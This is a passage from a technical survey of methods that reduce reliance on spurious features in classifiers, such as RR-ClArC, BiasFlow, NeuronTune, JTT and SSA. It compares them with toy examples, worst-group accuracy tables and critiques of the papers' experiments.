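The choice of probe data matters, at least on Waterbirds. When Zheng and colleagues built the probe set from training images, worst-group accuracy hardly improved on ERM. Using half the validation set worked much better, even though it contained far fewer images. Keeping only the most confident predictions helped further, but keeping too small a share left too little data for retraining. The competing methods did worse when given the same probe set, so selecting confident examples does not by itself produce the gain. However, Zheng and colleagues used training data for NICO and ImageNet-9, which suggests that training images are not always a problem.

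Part of the improvement on Waterbirds would probably occur without the shortcut loss, because the validation set is better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues saw last-layer retraining beat ERM under that condition. Drawing equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified examples balances the data further, including on datasets whose validation sets are as skewed as their training sets.

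The remaining ablations (experiments that remove or vary one part of a method) used CheXpert. A moderate value of $\eta$ gave the best worst-group accuracy. Six directions worked best, and Zheng and colleagues note that CheXpert has six combinations of race and gender. The match may be a coincidence, since they tried only two, four, six and eight directions, and a network could encode three races and two genders with fewer than six. They also settled on six for CivilComments, which has eight identities.

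They then replaced the learned directions with random ones. The method still helped, and retraining without the shortcut loss gave the worst result. This casts doubt on the explanation that ShortcutProbe works by finding the directions that carry the spurious attribute. Better-balanced data cannot explain the improvement, because retraining without the shortcut loss also used held-out data.

Some of the apparent benefit of the shortcut loss may come from larger training steps, which move the last layer further from its ERM starting point. A random six-dimensional subspace of 2,048 features keeps on average only 0.3% of a feature vector's squared length, so the last layer receives almost the same input for every image. If its two classes start out evenly matched, the shortcut loss stays near 0.69. Dividing by this nearly constant loss amounts to ordinary retraining with the gradient multiplied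 by $\lambda/0.69$. With $\lambda = 50$, the value chosen for CheXpert, the steps would be about 72 times as large as those from $L_{\text{ori}}$ alone at the same learning rate. The paper labels the run without the shortcut loss "$\lambda = 0$", which would mean no training at all in the printed formula, and it does not report retuning the learning rate for that run. Minimising $L_{\text{ori}}$ alone with correspondingly larger steps would test this explanation, but the published ablations do not include such a run.

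## Penalties that suppress spurious features without maximising a loss

Several other methods, like Roy and Boddeti's entropy penalty, try to make a classifier insensitive to the spurious attribute without maximising a loss. They act on the output's response to a direction in feature space, the distance between groups' average features, the effect of changing an attribute, or the activity of individual units.

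### Sensitivity along a known direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, fine-tune a trained network until its output stops responding to one direction $v$ in its features. Their method, RR-ClArC (right-reason class artifact compensation), adds the squared slope of the output along that direction to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(\phi(x)), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_{\phi} h(\phi(x)) \cdot v\big)^2\Big]$$

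Here $\phi(x)$ is the output of a chosen layer and $h$ is all the layers above it. That layer and everything below it stay fixed, because otherwise the features would change and $v$ would no longer point along the spurious attribute.

The small model from the previous section multiplies a single background feature, $s = +1$ for water and $-1$ for land, by a weight $w$. The slope of its score is $w$, so the penalty is $\lambda w^2$. This penalty is smallest only at $w = 0$, no matter how often the background matches the label, whereas maximising the shortcut loss does not guarantee $w = 0$.

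The ordinary loss still rewards use of the background, so a finite penalty shrinks the weight without removing it. On the toy dataset's training distribution, with a bird cue that is right for 92% of images, the best weights are:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Bird weight | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 2.44 | 2.94 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.07 |

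Even with the weakest penalty, the model follows the bird cue when the two cues disagree, although 95% of the examples are bias-aligned. This works because the penalty applies to the score rather than the predicted probability. The slope of the probability falls from 0.21 at $w = 2$ to 0.07 at $w = 4$, where the probability is close to its limit, so a penalty on that slope could increase a large weight further.

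With several classes, RR-ClArC penalises a weighted sum of the class scores. If every class had weight 1, a rise in one score could cancel a fall in another, so Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each weight to −1 or 1 for each image. They can also restrict the penalty to one class, so that the model can still use the same feature for other classes where it is harmless.

### Projecting the direction out

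P-ClArC, an earlier method in the same family, leaves the network's weights alone. At test time it changes each image's features along $v$ until they match the average for images without the artefact:

$$\phi'(x) = \phi(x) + \gamma(x)\, v$$

$\gamma(x)$ is the size of the change that the image needs. Making this change suits an artefact such as a timestamp, which most photographs lack, because the network then treats every photograph as an ordinary one. It works less well when both values of the attribute are common. If water is the artefact in the toy dataset, P-ClArC gives every image a land background. The ERM classifier in the table then scores even a clear waterbird at $2.44 - 2.94 = -0.50$, so it labels every image a landbird. RR-ClArC avoids this by retraining the layers that use the feature. Unlike P-ClArC, it can also correct one class at a time.

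Both methods depend on an accurate $v$. A common way to find it is to train a linear classifier to separate images with and without the artefact and use its weights as the direction. However, the weights that best separate two sets need not point from one set to the other. Suppose an artefact raises only the first of two features, whose noise has a correlation of 0.8. The best linear separator has weights proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, because subtracting the second feature cancels some of the noise. The cosine between these weights and the true direction, $(1, 0)$, is only 0.78.

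Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between the features and the artefact label. For a yes-or-no label, this points along the difference between the average features of images with and without the artefact. To test this direction, they inserted artefacts into images and measured how the features of a VGG-16 network changed. The artefacts were a hidden message in skin-lesion images, extra brightness in hand X-rays and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. The covariance direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while directions from linear classifiers and regressions stayed below 0.6.

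The researchers then fine-tuned networks on these datasets and on CelebA, where collars are rare among people with blond hair. In heatmaps of what contributed to VGG-16's predictions, RR-ClArC reduced the artefact's contribution more reliably than its competitors, which included P-ClArC and a method that penalises attention to marked pixels. The pixel-based method tended to fail on the brightness and hidden-message artefacts because these artefacts have no location. Heatmaps are only indirect evidence of robustness, since they do not measure accuracy on bias-conflicting images. RR-ClArC needs bias annotations for the images used to estimate $v$, but not an outline of the artefact in each image.

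### Distances between group averages

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, train the whole network so that the groups within a class have similar average features. If $\mu_{y,a}$ is the average feature vector of the group with label $y$ and attribute value $a$, their penalty, BiasFlow Regularization (BFR), is

$$\lambda\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y} \frac{\lVert \mu_{y,1} - \mu_{y,0} \rVert^2}{D}$$

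where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $D$ the number of features. On Waterbirds, the penalty draws the average waterbird on water and the average waterbird on land together. Comparing averages within a class leaves the difference between classes alone, as class-conditional independence does, but it is a much weaker requirement.

Deng and colleagues state that equal averages do not imply that the distributions are equal or that the attribute has been erased. For example, a feature could be 0 for every waterbird on land, and −1 or +1 with equal probability for waterbirds on water. Both averages are 0, but the feature's absolute value always reveals the background.

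The averages are also hard to estimate for small groups. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains an average of 1.5 waterbirds on land, and more than half of such batches contain fewer than two. In those batches, BFR uses a stored, possibly outdated average from earlier batches. Gradients don't flow through the stored average, so the update moves only the more common group's average.

The most informative experiment tests the features separately from the classifier trained with them. Deng and colleagues froze ResNet-18 networks trained on CelebA and fitted a new last layer to the original, biased training data. A Group DRO network had 86.3% worst-group accuracy with its own last layer and 40.7% with the new one, close to an ERM network's 40.0%. With BFR added to Group DRO, the new layer reached 64.1%. The accuracy of a linear gender predictor on the same features fell from 92.5% to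 72.2%, so BFR removed some of the gender information but not all of it.

Further training reversed most of the gain. After 30 more passes of ERM through the biased data, this time updating the whole network, worst-group accuracy was 44.4% with BFR and 42.6% without it. The benefit for the original classifiers also varied:

| Dataset | Group DRO: worst group | Group DRO with BFR: worst group |
|---|---|---|
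| CelebA, hair colour | 86.3 ± 0.5% | 88.0 ± 1.5% |
| Waterbirds | 88.8 ± 1.1% | 89.9 ± 0.5% |
| CelebA, smiling, two spurious attributes | 55.7 ± 0.5% | 68.3 ± 4.4% |
| UrbanCars, two spurious attributes | 74.1 ± 1.2% | 87.5 ± 0.2% |

Both methods use bias annotations for every training image, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one with ERM, which BFR beat by 26 points on UrbanCars. But on the two datasets with large gains, the researchers selected models by average accuracy. Group DRO might have done better if they had selected by worst-group accuracy, as they did on the other two.

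### Splitting the worst group's error

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, also use group averages, but they measure how much the last layer relies on the differences. Their method, SCER, defines a spurious difference $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ between backgrounds within a class, and a core difference $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ between classes on the same background. For a linear classifier with weights $\beta$ and features with covariance $\Sigma$, let

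$$S = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}, \qquad R = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}$$

These are the changes in the classifier's score, in standard deviations, when only the background or only the bird changes. Park and colleagues show that the error of the worst group is

$$E = \Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2}|S| - \tfrac{1}{2}R\big),$$

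where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They write $\pm S$ and let the worse group determine the sign, which amounts to the absolute value. If $R = 3$, a classifier with $S = 2$ gets 31% of its worst group wrong, and one that ignores the background gets 7% wrong. The result assumes normally distributed features with the same covariance in every group, a background effect that is the same for both classes, and minority groups that are almost absent from training.

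SCER adds $\lambda_{\text{spur}} S - \lambda_{\text{core}} R$ to the Group DRO loss. The error formula uses $|S|$, but this expression uses $S$, so its spurious term keeps falling when $S$ becomes negative and the classifier uses the background in reverse. The printed definitions also depart from the formula by taking the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences, which turns $(1, -1)$ into the perpendicular vector $(1, 1)$. The loss also averages over the weight vectors of all classes. In a two-class network, cross-entropy pushes the two vectors in opposite directions, and if they are exact opposites, their contributions cancel however much the classifier relies on the background. The theorem therefore gives a reason to reduce $|S|$, but does not show that the printed loss does so.

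With bias annotations for both training and validation data, SCER reached 91.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. The paper compares these figures with 78.6% and 89.0% for Group DRO, quoted from earlier work. But Sagawa and colleagues reported more than 90% for Group DRO on Waterbirds in 2019, so SCER's apparent 12.6-point gain on that dataset probably reflects a weak baseline.

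The experiments on coloured digits are better evidence, because Park and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. When colour matched the label for 95% of the training images, SCER scored 72.8% and Group DRO 70.7%. At 99%, they scored 56.0% and 38.7%, and when one group was missing from training, 59.6% and 44.1%. At 95%, SCER scored 71.6% with either the spurious term or the core term alone. The terms seem to help most when the minority group is tiny, though the reason is unclear.

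### An attribute's estimated causal effect

The penalties so far require someone to decide that an attribute is spurious. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, try to avoid this decision by estimating how much each attribute affects the label. They then train the classifier so that changing the attribute has the same effect on its prediction:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x) - f(x'_i) - \hat\tau_i\big)^2\Big]$$

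The input $x'_i$ is a version of $x$ in which only attribute $i$ differs, and $\hat\tau_i$ is the estimated effect of that difference. A spurious attribute has a true effect of zero, so a correct estimate makes the penalty smallest when the prediction ignores the attribute. An incorrect estimate makes it smallest when the prediction depends on the attribute. In the one-feature model, an estimate of 0.3 for the effect of water on the probability of "waterbird" would lead to $w = 0.62$ instead of zero.

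Errors this large occurred when the spurious correlation was strong. In an image task with rotation as the spurious attribute, the estimated effect rose from about zero without a correlation to around 0.3 when rotation matched the label 99% of the time. In synthetic text with a hidden common cause, the estimate reached about 0.7.

The paper's theorem tolerates some error, but it concerns a simpler penalty. The features are fixed and divided into separate causal and spurious blocks, and the penalty multiplies the size of each block's weights by $1/|\hat\tau_i|$. Suppose there are $K$ causal and $J$ spurious blocks. The desired classifier has weights $w^{\text{des}}$ and uses only the causal blocks, while the ordinary maximum-margin classifier has weights $w^{\text{mm}}$ and uses both kinds. With a strong enough penalty, the objective favours the desired classifier if, for every causal block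 $k$ and spurious block $j$,

$$\frac{|\hat\tau_j|}{|\hat\tau_k|} \cdot \frac{\lVert w^{\text{des}}_k\rVert - \lVert w^{\text{mm}}_k\rVert}{\lVert w^{\text{mm}}_j\rVert} < \frac{J}{K}$$

For example, suppose there is one block of each kind, with weights $(1, 0)$ in the desired classifier and $(0.8, 0.6)$ in the other. The second fraction is then one third, so the condition holds as long as the spurious estimate is less than three times the causal one. For the desired classifier to beat every other classifier of the same size, the causal estimate must be larger than the spurious one. The theorem does not cover the penalty on differences in predictions, which uses the estimates as targets, so their values matter and not just their order.

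Kumar and colleagues tested their method on the rotated images, synthetic text and tweets. Altering the spurious attribute generally changed its predicted probabilities less than those of the other methods, but this measure favours the method because it is close to what the method minimises. Average accuracy across the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples was higher than ERM's on the synthetic text and about the same on the other two datasets. Nobody has to specify which attributes are spurious, but training requires the attributes' values and altered versions of the inputs. For the tweets, the researchers used GPT-3 to write the altered versions.

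*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses altered inputs for a known spurious attribute and needs far fewer of them, often under 3% of the training data. Its penalty compares how much each feature contributes to each class score across the two inputs in a pair. If the predictions conflict within too many pairs, the algorithm scales down the ordinary gradient so that the correction dominates.

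### Switching off individual units

The researchers behind ShortcutProbe developed another method that needs no bias annotations. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for units in the last feature layer that are more active when the network makes mistakes. For unit $i$ and class $y$, they calculate

$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{median}\big(|\phi_i(x)| : \text{misclassified}\big) - \mathrm{median}\big(|\phi_i(x)| : \text{correct}\big)$$

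using validation images of class $y$. If the difference is positive for any class, the method sets the unit to zero for all classes and retrains the last layer on class-balanced batches. A unit that responds to water would typically be more active for misclassified landbirds than for correctly classified ones, for example, so the method would switch it off.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
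|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Class-balanced retraining only | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |

Measured by these worst-group accuracies, switching off units accounts for most of the gain on CelebA and almost none on CivilComments. Zheng and colleagues selected models without group labels, using the total size of the differences $\delta_i^y$, but the method still needs held-out data with class labels. When they identified units from the training images instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA.

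Reducing a unit's activity is not enough. In a CelebA experiment that retrained on half the validation data, setting the selected units to zero gave 87.3%, while multiplying them by 0.2 gave 71.5%, slightly worse than leaving them unchanged. This is probably because the last layer can compensate with weights five times as large.

### When one direction carries both kinds of information

All these methods become harder to use when the same part of the network carries the spurious attribute and the information that defines the label. Suppose that one unit has the value 6 for waterbirds on water, 4 for waterbirds on land, 2 for landbirds on water and 0 for landbirds on land. A threshold of 3 separates the birds perfectly, but the background also moves the unit by 2. If the network has no other feature that could separate the two influences, the methods have these effects:

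| Method | Effect on the mixed unit | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| RR-ClArC | Drives its weight towards zero | Bird and background |
| P-ClArC | Gives it the same value for every image | Bird and background |
| BFR | Shrinks it, which the last layer can undo | Possibly neither |
| SCER, equal strengths | Favours it, because the birds differ by 4 and the backgrounds by 2 | Neither |
| Causal Effect Regularization, correct estimate | Drives its weight towards zero | Bird and background |
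| NeuronTune | Sets it to zero if misclassified landbirds are mostly on water | Bird and background |

A second unit that responds only to the background would help some of these methods, because the classifier could subtract it from the first unit and keep the signal from the bird. RR-ClArC permits this because the combination does not change with the background. NeuronTune would probably switch off both units, since misclassified landbirds on water activate both. The theory in the NeuronTune paper assumes that every unit responds about equally to core and spurious information, so switching one off always removes some of both.

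A badly estimated direction can cause the same damage even when the features are separate. Suppose the toy dataset has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 or −1. Because 95% of the images are bias-aligned, the difference between the average water image and the average land image is proportional to $(0.9, 1)$, which is almost as much bird as background. A classifier insensitive to this direction must give the background −0.9 times the weight of the bird, so it counts each background as evidence against the type of bird that usually appears on it. Computing the difference within each class avoids the problem.

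Deng and colleagues tried a variant of BFR that penalises variation along such a pooled direction. In a single run on CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.6% to 38.3% for DFR and from 75.7% to 0.6% for JTT. They attribute these drops to losing information about hair colour.

The within-class version also removed information about attributes other than gender. In networks trained with Group DRO, adding BFR lowered a linear predictor's accuracy on lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8% and on heavy makeup from 85.5% to 70.2%. Accuracy on narrow eyes, which are nearly unrelated to gender in this dataset, hardly changed. Losing this information matters little for recognising blond hair, but it could matter for a later task. When the researchers reused the features to detect smiles, BFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for the Group DRO network and lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0%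 for the JTT network.

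## What each objective must be told about the bias

Every method described so far needs some information about the spurious attribute. Researchers often say a method uses no group labels when it still uses some, so it helps to separate four kinds of information.

Annotations may cover all the training data, as in Group DRO, or only a small set that the method uses for fitting, as in DFR. They may also be used only for model selection, where training ignores the attribute but researchers choose the stopping point and other settings by worst-group accuracy on annotated validation data. A method may instead use no annotations and rely on the attribute's name or on an assumption about how bias appears in a trained network.

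The table sorts the objectives by the annotations they use. Researchers who annotate the training data usually annotate validation data as well.

| Objective | Bias annotations | What else someone must supply or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, group reweighting and subsampling, Common Gradient Descent | All training data | The annotated attribute is the one that causes the errors |
| Group DRO with shifts inside groups | All training data | A limit on how far the features may shift |
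| Attribute adversaries, with reversed loss, entropy or mutual information | All training data | The adversary can find the attribute if it is there |
| BFR, SCER | All training data | Group averages capture the attribute's influence |
| Causal Effect Regularization | All training data, for every candidate attribute | Altered inputs and roughly correct estimates of each effect |
| DFR | A small set, balanced by group | The network has already learned useful features |
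| Deep Concept Removal | A separate set of examples of the attribute | A linear classifier can recognise the attribute |
| RR-ClArC, P-ClArC | The images used to estimate the direction | One direction carries the attribute |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | A small set of paired inputs | The attribute's name, and a way to alter it alone |
| JTT | Model selection only | Early mistakes are mostly bias-conflicting |
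| AFR | None for training | Poorly predicted examples are mostly bias-conflicting |
| DFR with class labels only | None for training | Balancing the classes also helps the smallest groups |
| SIFER | None for training | A small network picks up shortcuts first |
| ShortcutProbe | None | Whatever draws the same answer from images of different classes is spurious |
| NeuronTune | None | Units that are more active during mistakes are spurious |

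### Why data alone cannot identify the spurious feature

The methods in the lower rows need an assumption because a training set cannot show by itself which of two predictive features is spurious. Suppose that each image in the toy dataset supplies two cues, one from the bird and one from the background. The bird cue matches the label for 92% of the images and the background cue for 95%, independently of each other. Each class of 500 images then divides as follows:

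| Bird cue | Background cue | Images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Matches the label | 437 |
| Matches the label | Conflicts with it | 23 |
| Conflicts with it | Matches the label | 38 |
| Conflicts with it | Conflicts with it | 2 |

An ornithologist could have labelled these images by type of bird, in which case the bird cue sometimes fails because some birds are hard to recognise. A geographer could have labelled the same images by site, coastal or inland, in which case the background cue sometimes fails because some photographs show little of the surroundings. The argument then runs:

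1. A feature is spurious if it accompanies the label without defining it, and what defines the label depends on the task.
2. The training set contains only inputs and labels.
3. The ornithologist's task and the geographer's task can produce identical training sets.
4. A method that receives only the training set must treat both tasks in the same way.
5. The ornithologist needs a classifier that follows the bird, and the geographer needs one that follows the background.
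6. The method therefore fails at least one of them.

The solution is to relax the second premise by adding information, such as data from a source where the correlation differs, or a pretrained model that already associates the word "waterbird" with birds. Rejecting the first premise, by calling a feature spurious if it is less accurate or simpler than another, could let the data identify the spurious feature, but in this example the less accurate feature is the bird. The third premise may seem doubtful when one feature always predicts the label correctly, since a method could rely on that feature. But real labels contain errors, and under a complete correlation, as with the bright dogs and dark cats, both features always predict the label correctly.

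In Group DRO, the annotations determine which feature the model learns to use. Given the same images and labels, it learns to rely on the bird if the annotations record the background, and on the background if they record the type of bird.

### Inferring groups from early mistakes

JTT replaces the annotations with its first network's mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, stop that network's training early and collect the examples it misclassifies into an error set $E$. The objective for the second network is

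$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

If the first network uses only the background, its error set is exactly the 50 bias-conflicting images in the toy dataset. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 19$, each group of 25 counts as much as a group of 475, and the background no longer predicts the label. If the first network trains so long that it memorises its data, the error set is empty and the second network is an ordinary ERM model. If the first network uses the bird cue instead, its 80 mistakes come from all four groups in proportion to their size, so the extra weight doesn't change the correlation between background and label.

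JTT therefore also assumes that a network of limited capacity or training time fits the spurious correlation first. ShortcutProbe assumes that when the trained network gives images of different classes the same label, the features those images share are spurious. Both methods infer the shortcut from the network's behaviour.

The toy dataset shows how this can go wrong. Fully trained ERM gives the background a weight of 2.94 and the bird 2.44, so its mistakes are the images with misleading backgrounds. If the background matched the label 90% of the time instead of 95%, its weight would be 2.20, and the mistakes would be the images with misleading birds. ShortcutProbe would then identify the bird cue as the shortcut, and JTT would give extra weight to images on which the bird cue fails. Both methods would push the classifier towards the background, although the classifier they started from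 was already right for 92% of every group. JTT's early stopping offers some protection, because a network may learn the background sooner even when the background ends up with the smaller weight.

Across four datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap to Group DRO, while average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues also compared JTT with two other methods that use no annotations in training. One of them, CVaR DRO, minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest current loss. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this average is an upper bound on every group's loss. But, as with Group DRO, a high loss can have causes other than the bias, and CVaR DRO did worse than JTT on all four datasets.

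Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. The biased one uses a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, and the other weights each example by

$$\frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B + \log p_D},$$

where $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the biased and the debiased network give to the true label. If $p_D$ is 0.5, an example with $p_B = 0.05$ gets a weight of 0.81, and one with $p_B = 0.95$ gets 0.07.

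### Fragility after convergence

Early mistakes are useful only for a limited time, so someone has to decide when to record them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to avoid this decision by waiting until the network fits all its training data. The method then blurs every training image and records whether the predicted label changes. Kumar reasons that the network classifies bias-aligned images by a shared rule but has to memorise the others one by one, and that memorised predictions change more easily.

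On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for 7.3% and 3.5% of the bias-aligned landbirds and waterbirds. This flagged 462 images, of which 169 were bias-conflicting. Within each class, Kumar treats flagged and unflagged images as two groups and samples all four groups equally often. By these counts, about 22% of the sampled images are bias-conflicting, compared with 5% in the original data and 50% if the true groups were used.

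Even this partial rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using true group labels gave 85.8% with the same architecture and training budget. These results come from one dataset with one run per method, without a comparison to other ways of inferring groups.

The test may also work for a reason other than memorisation. Blur destroys the fine detail that identifies a bird but preserves the colour and coarse structure of the background. A blurred landbird on water may be classified as a waterbird because the background survives the blur. If so, the test works only when the spurious attribute is coarser than the target. It could fail on the metal tokens in chest X-rays, which a blur might erase before it hides the disease.

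### Concepts, gradients and class names

Some recent methods look for the spurious attribute inside the network rather than among the examples it misclassifies. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) starts with a frozen classifier and held-out images labelled only by class. For each class, the method cuts patches from the images that the network assigns to it and factorises the patches' activations into a small number of non-negative "concepts", such as sea or feathers.

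The method then takes each misclassified image and moves its activations one gradient step towards the correct answer. If the network missed a waterbird and the step adds the sea concept, the network was evidently relying on sea to recognise waterbirds. If it mistook a landbird for a waterbird, the step should remove sea. A concept's score is the average of how often the first type of step adds it and how often the second type removes it. This assumes that a missed waterbird lacks the spurious cue more often than it lacks the features of a waterbird.

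Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts at test time, with no retraining, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The Waterbirds concepts matched the background fairly well, but the CelebA concepts' correlation with gender averaged only 0.16, so the method improved accuracy for blond men without clearly isolating gender. Vitry and colleagues also examined known biases when they chose the patch size and the score above which a concept counts as spurious, so the method used more information than its procedure suggests.

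Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, obtain their concepts from a diffusion model that learns to reconstruct each image from a set of separate tokens. They train a linear classifier on the tokens, select the images it classifies most confidently, and treat the tokens that contribute most to its decisions as spurious. They use each image's values for these tokens to estimate its attribute label, which they supply to Group DRO. As in the 90% example above, the method mistakes the bird for the bias if the bird cue has the larger weight.

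Information about the target can help avoid that mistake. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the class names to CLIP's text encoder and removes the resulting directions from the image features. A classifier trained on the remaining features has to rely more on the background, so its mistakes indicate the groups more accurately. On Waterbirds, this classifier's mistakes included 80.4% of the smallest group, and 44.3% of the images it flagged belonged to that group. The figures for JTT with the same features were 78.6% and 24.1%. The class names provide the information that the ornithologist and the geographer would have to add to their identical datasets.

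*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the images within each class by a pretrained encoder's features, on the assumption that conspicuous spurious attributes shape the clusters. It then fine-tunes an image generator to produce more images of the rare clusters and a balanced synthetic set for refitting the last layer. Worst-group accuracy reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead of a spurious attribute.

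### Spreading a few labels

A small set of annotations can do more than guide model selection. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, use annotated validation images to train a predictor of the attribute, let it label the training set, and run Group DRO with the predicted groups. The method, SSA, works as follows:

1. Train the attribute predictor on part of the annotated images, and on those unannotated images for which its own prediction is confident enough to serve as a label.
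2. Set the required confidence separately for each group, so that no group supplies more images than the smallest one.
3. Predict the attribute for training images that the predictor has not used, and repeat with other splits until every image has a label.
4. Train the final classifier by Group DRO.

The second step keeps the common groups from outnumbering the rare ones. With 5% of CelebA's validation labels, the predictor trained on only four annotated blond men. Under a single confidence threshold, it added 45,897 women without blond hair and 712 blond men. With separate thresholds, each group contributed between 501 and 716 images, including the annotated ones. Accuracy in predicting the gender of blond men rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

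The table gives worst-group accuracies from the same paper, which takes the first four rows from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Annotations | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | Validation | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
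| SSA | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| SSA | 5% of validation | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

SSA matched Group DRO on all four datasets without annotated training images, and removing 95% of the validation labels lowered its performance by at most about three points. For anyone who can annotate a few hundred examples, this is a strong argument against methods that use validation labels only to choose settings.

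Predicted labels are uncertain, and some photographs really do show both land and water. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, therefore keep the predictor's probabilities. If $q_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, their objective, PG-DRO, is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i q_{ig}\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i q_{ig}$$

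A landbird whose background is water with probability 0.6 contributes 60% of its loss to the landbird-on-water group and 40% to the landbird-on-land group. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is Group DRO with the size correction. PG-DRO reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for Group DRO with true labels. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Its advantage is clearer with few labels. With 5% of the validation annotations, it scored 89.2% and 89.4%, about two to three points more than SSA.

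### What validation labels contribute

JTT and LfF never see the attribute during training, but they depend heavily on annotated validation data. Luo and colleagues list JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with these annotations and 40.6% without them. LfF falls from 77.2% to 24.4%. Luo and colleagues' ERM baseline scores 44.6%, so without annotations both methods do worse than no correction. Their table gives each method the same average accuracy with and without annotations, which is unlikely for differently selected models and suggests a copying error in that column. The 40.6% also appears in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, where no method had group labels, but the two papers may have used the same settings or source.

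DFR shows a similar but smaller gap. It reaches 88.3% on CelebA with group labels, and 72.2% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments with only class labels. Those figures come from different papers, and Zheng and colleagues refitted the last layer on half the validation set, so the missing group labels may not explain the whole 16-point gap. On Waterbirds the gap is under three points, probably because its validation set is better balanced.

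Average accuracy is a poor substitute for these labels when the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data. On the toy dataset, selecting by average accuracy picks the background classifier. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) also shows that average accuracy can mislead early stopping. As a network trained on Waterbirds began to unlearn the shortcut, its accuracy on bias-conflicting images kept rising, but its average accuracy fell for a time.

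The "price of unawareness" measures the damage from choosing settings without bias labels. It is the best worst-group accuracy among all candidate settings, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the candidate with the highest validation accuracy. A price of 1 means that the labels would not have helped. The Waterbirds validation images were weighted to restore the training correlation, because the balanced set would have revealed the bias. MaskTune, the third method in the comparison, hides the regions a network relies on most and then fine-tunes the network.

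| Method | Waterbirds: selected model | Waterbirds: mean of candidates | Waterbirds: price | CelebA: selected model | CelebA: mean of candidates | CelebA: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 | 34.8% | 24.5% | 1.01 |
| JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |
| LfF | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 1.53 | 37.0% | 29.9% | 1.07 |

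For JTT and LfF, choosing the model with the best validation accuracy gave a lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random would have on average. Group DRO, selected in the same way but trained with annotated data, still reached 68.5% and 85.7%. All these figures are low partly because the researchers used a smaller network and, for CelebA, only 15% of the training images.

TAB has no settings to select. It records each example's loss throughout training, splits every class into two clusters by these histories, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. It reached 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA. Both results beat ERM but are far below what the other methods achieve with validation labels.

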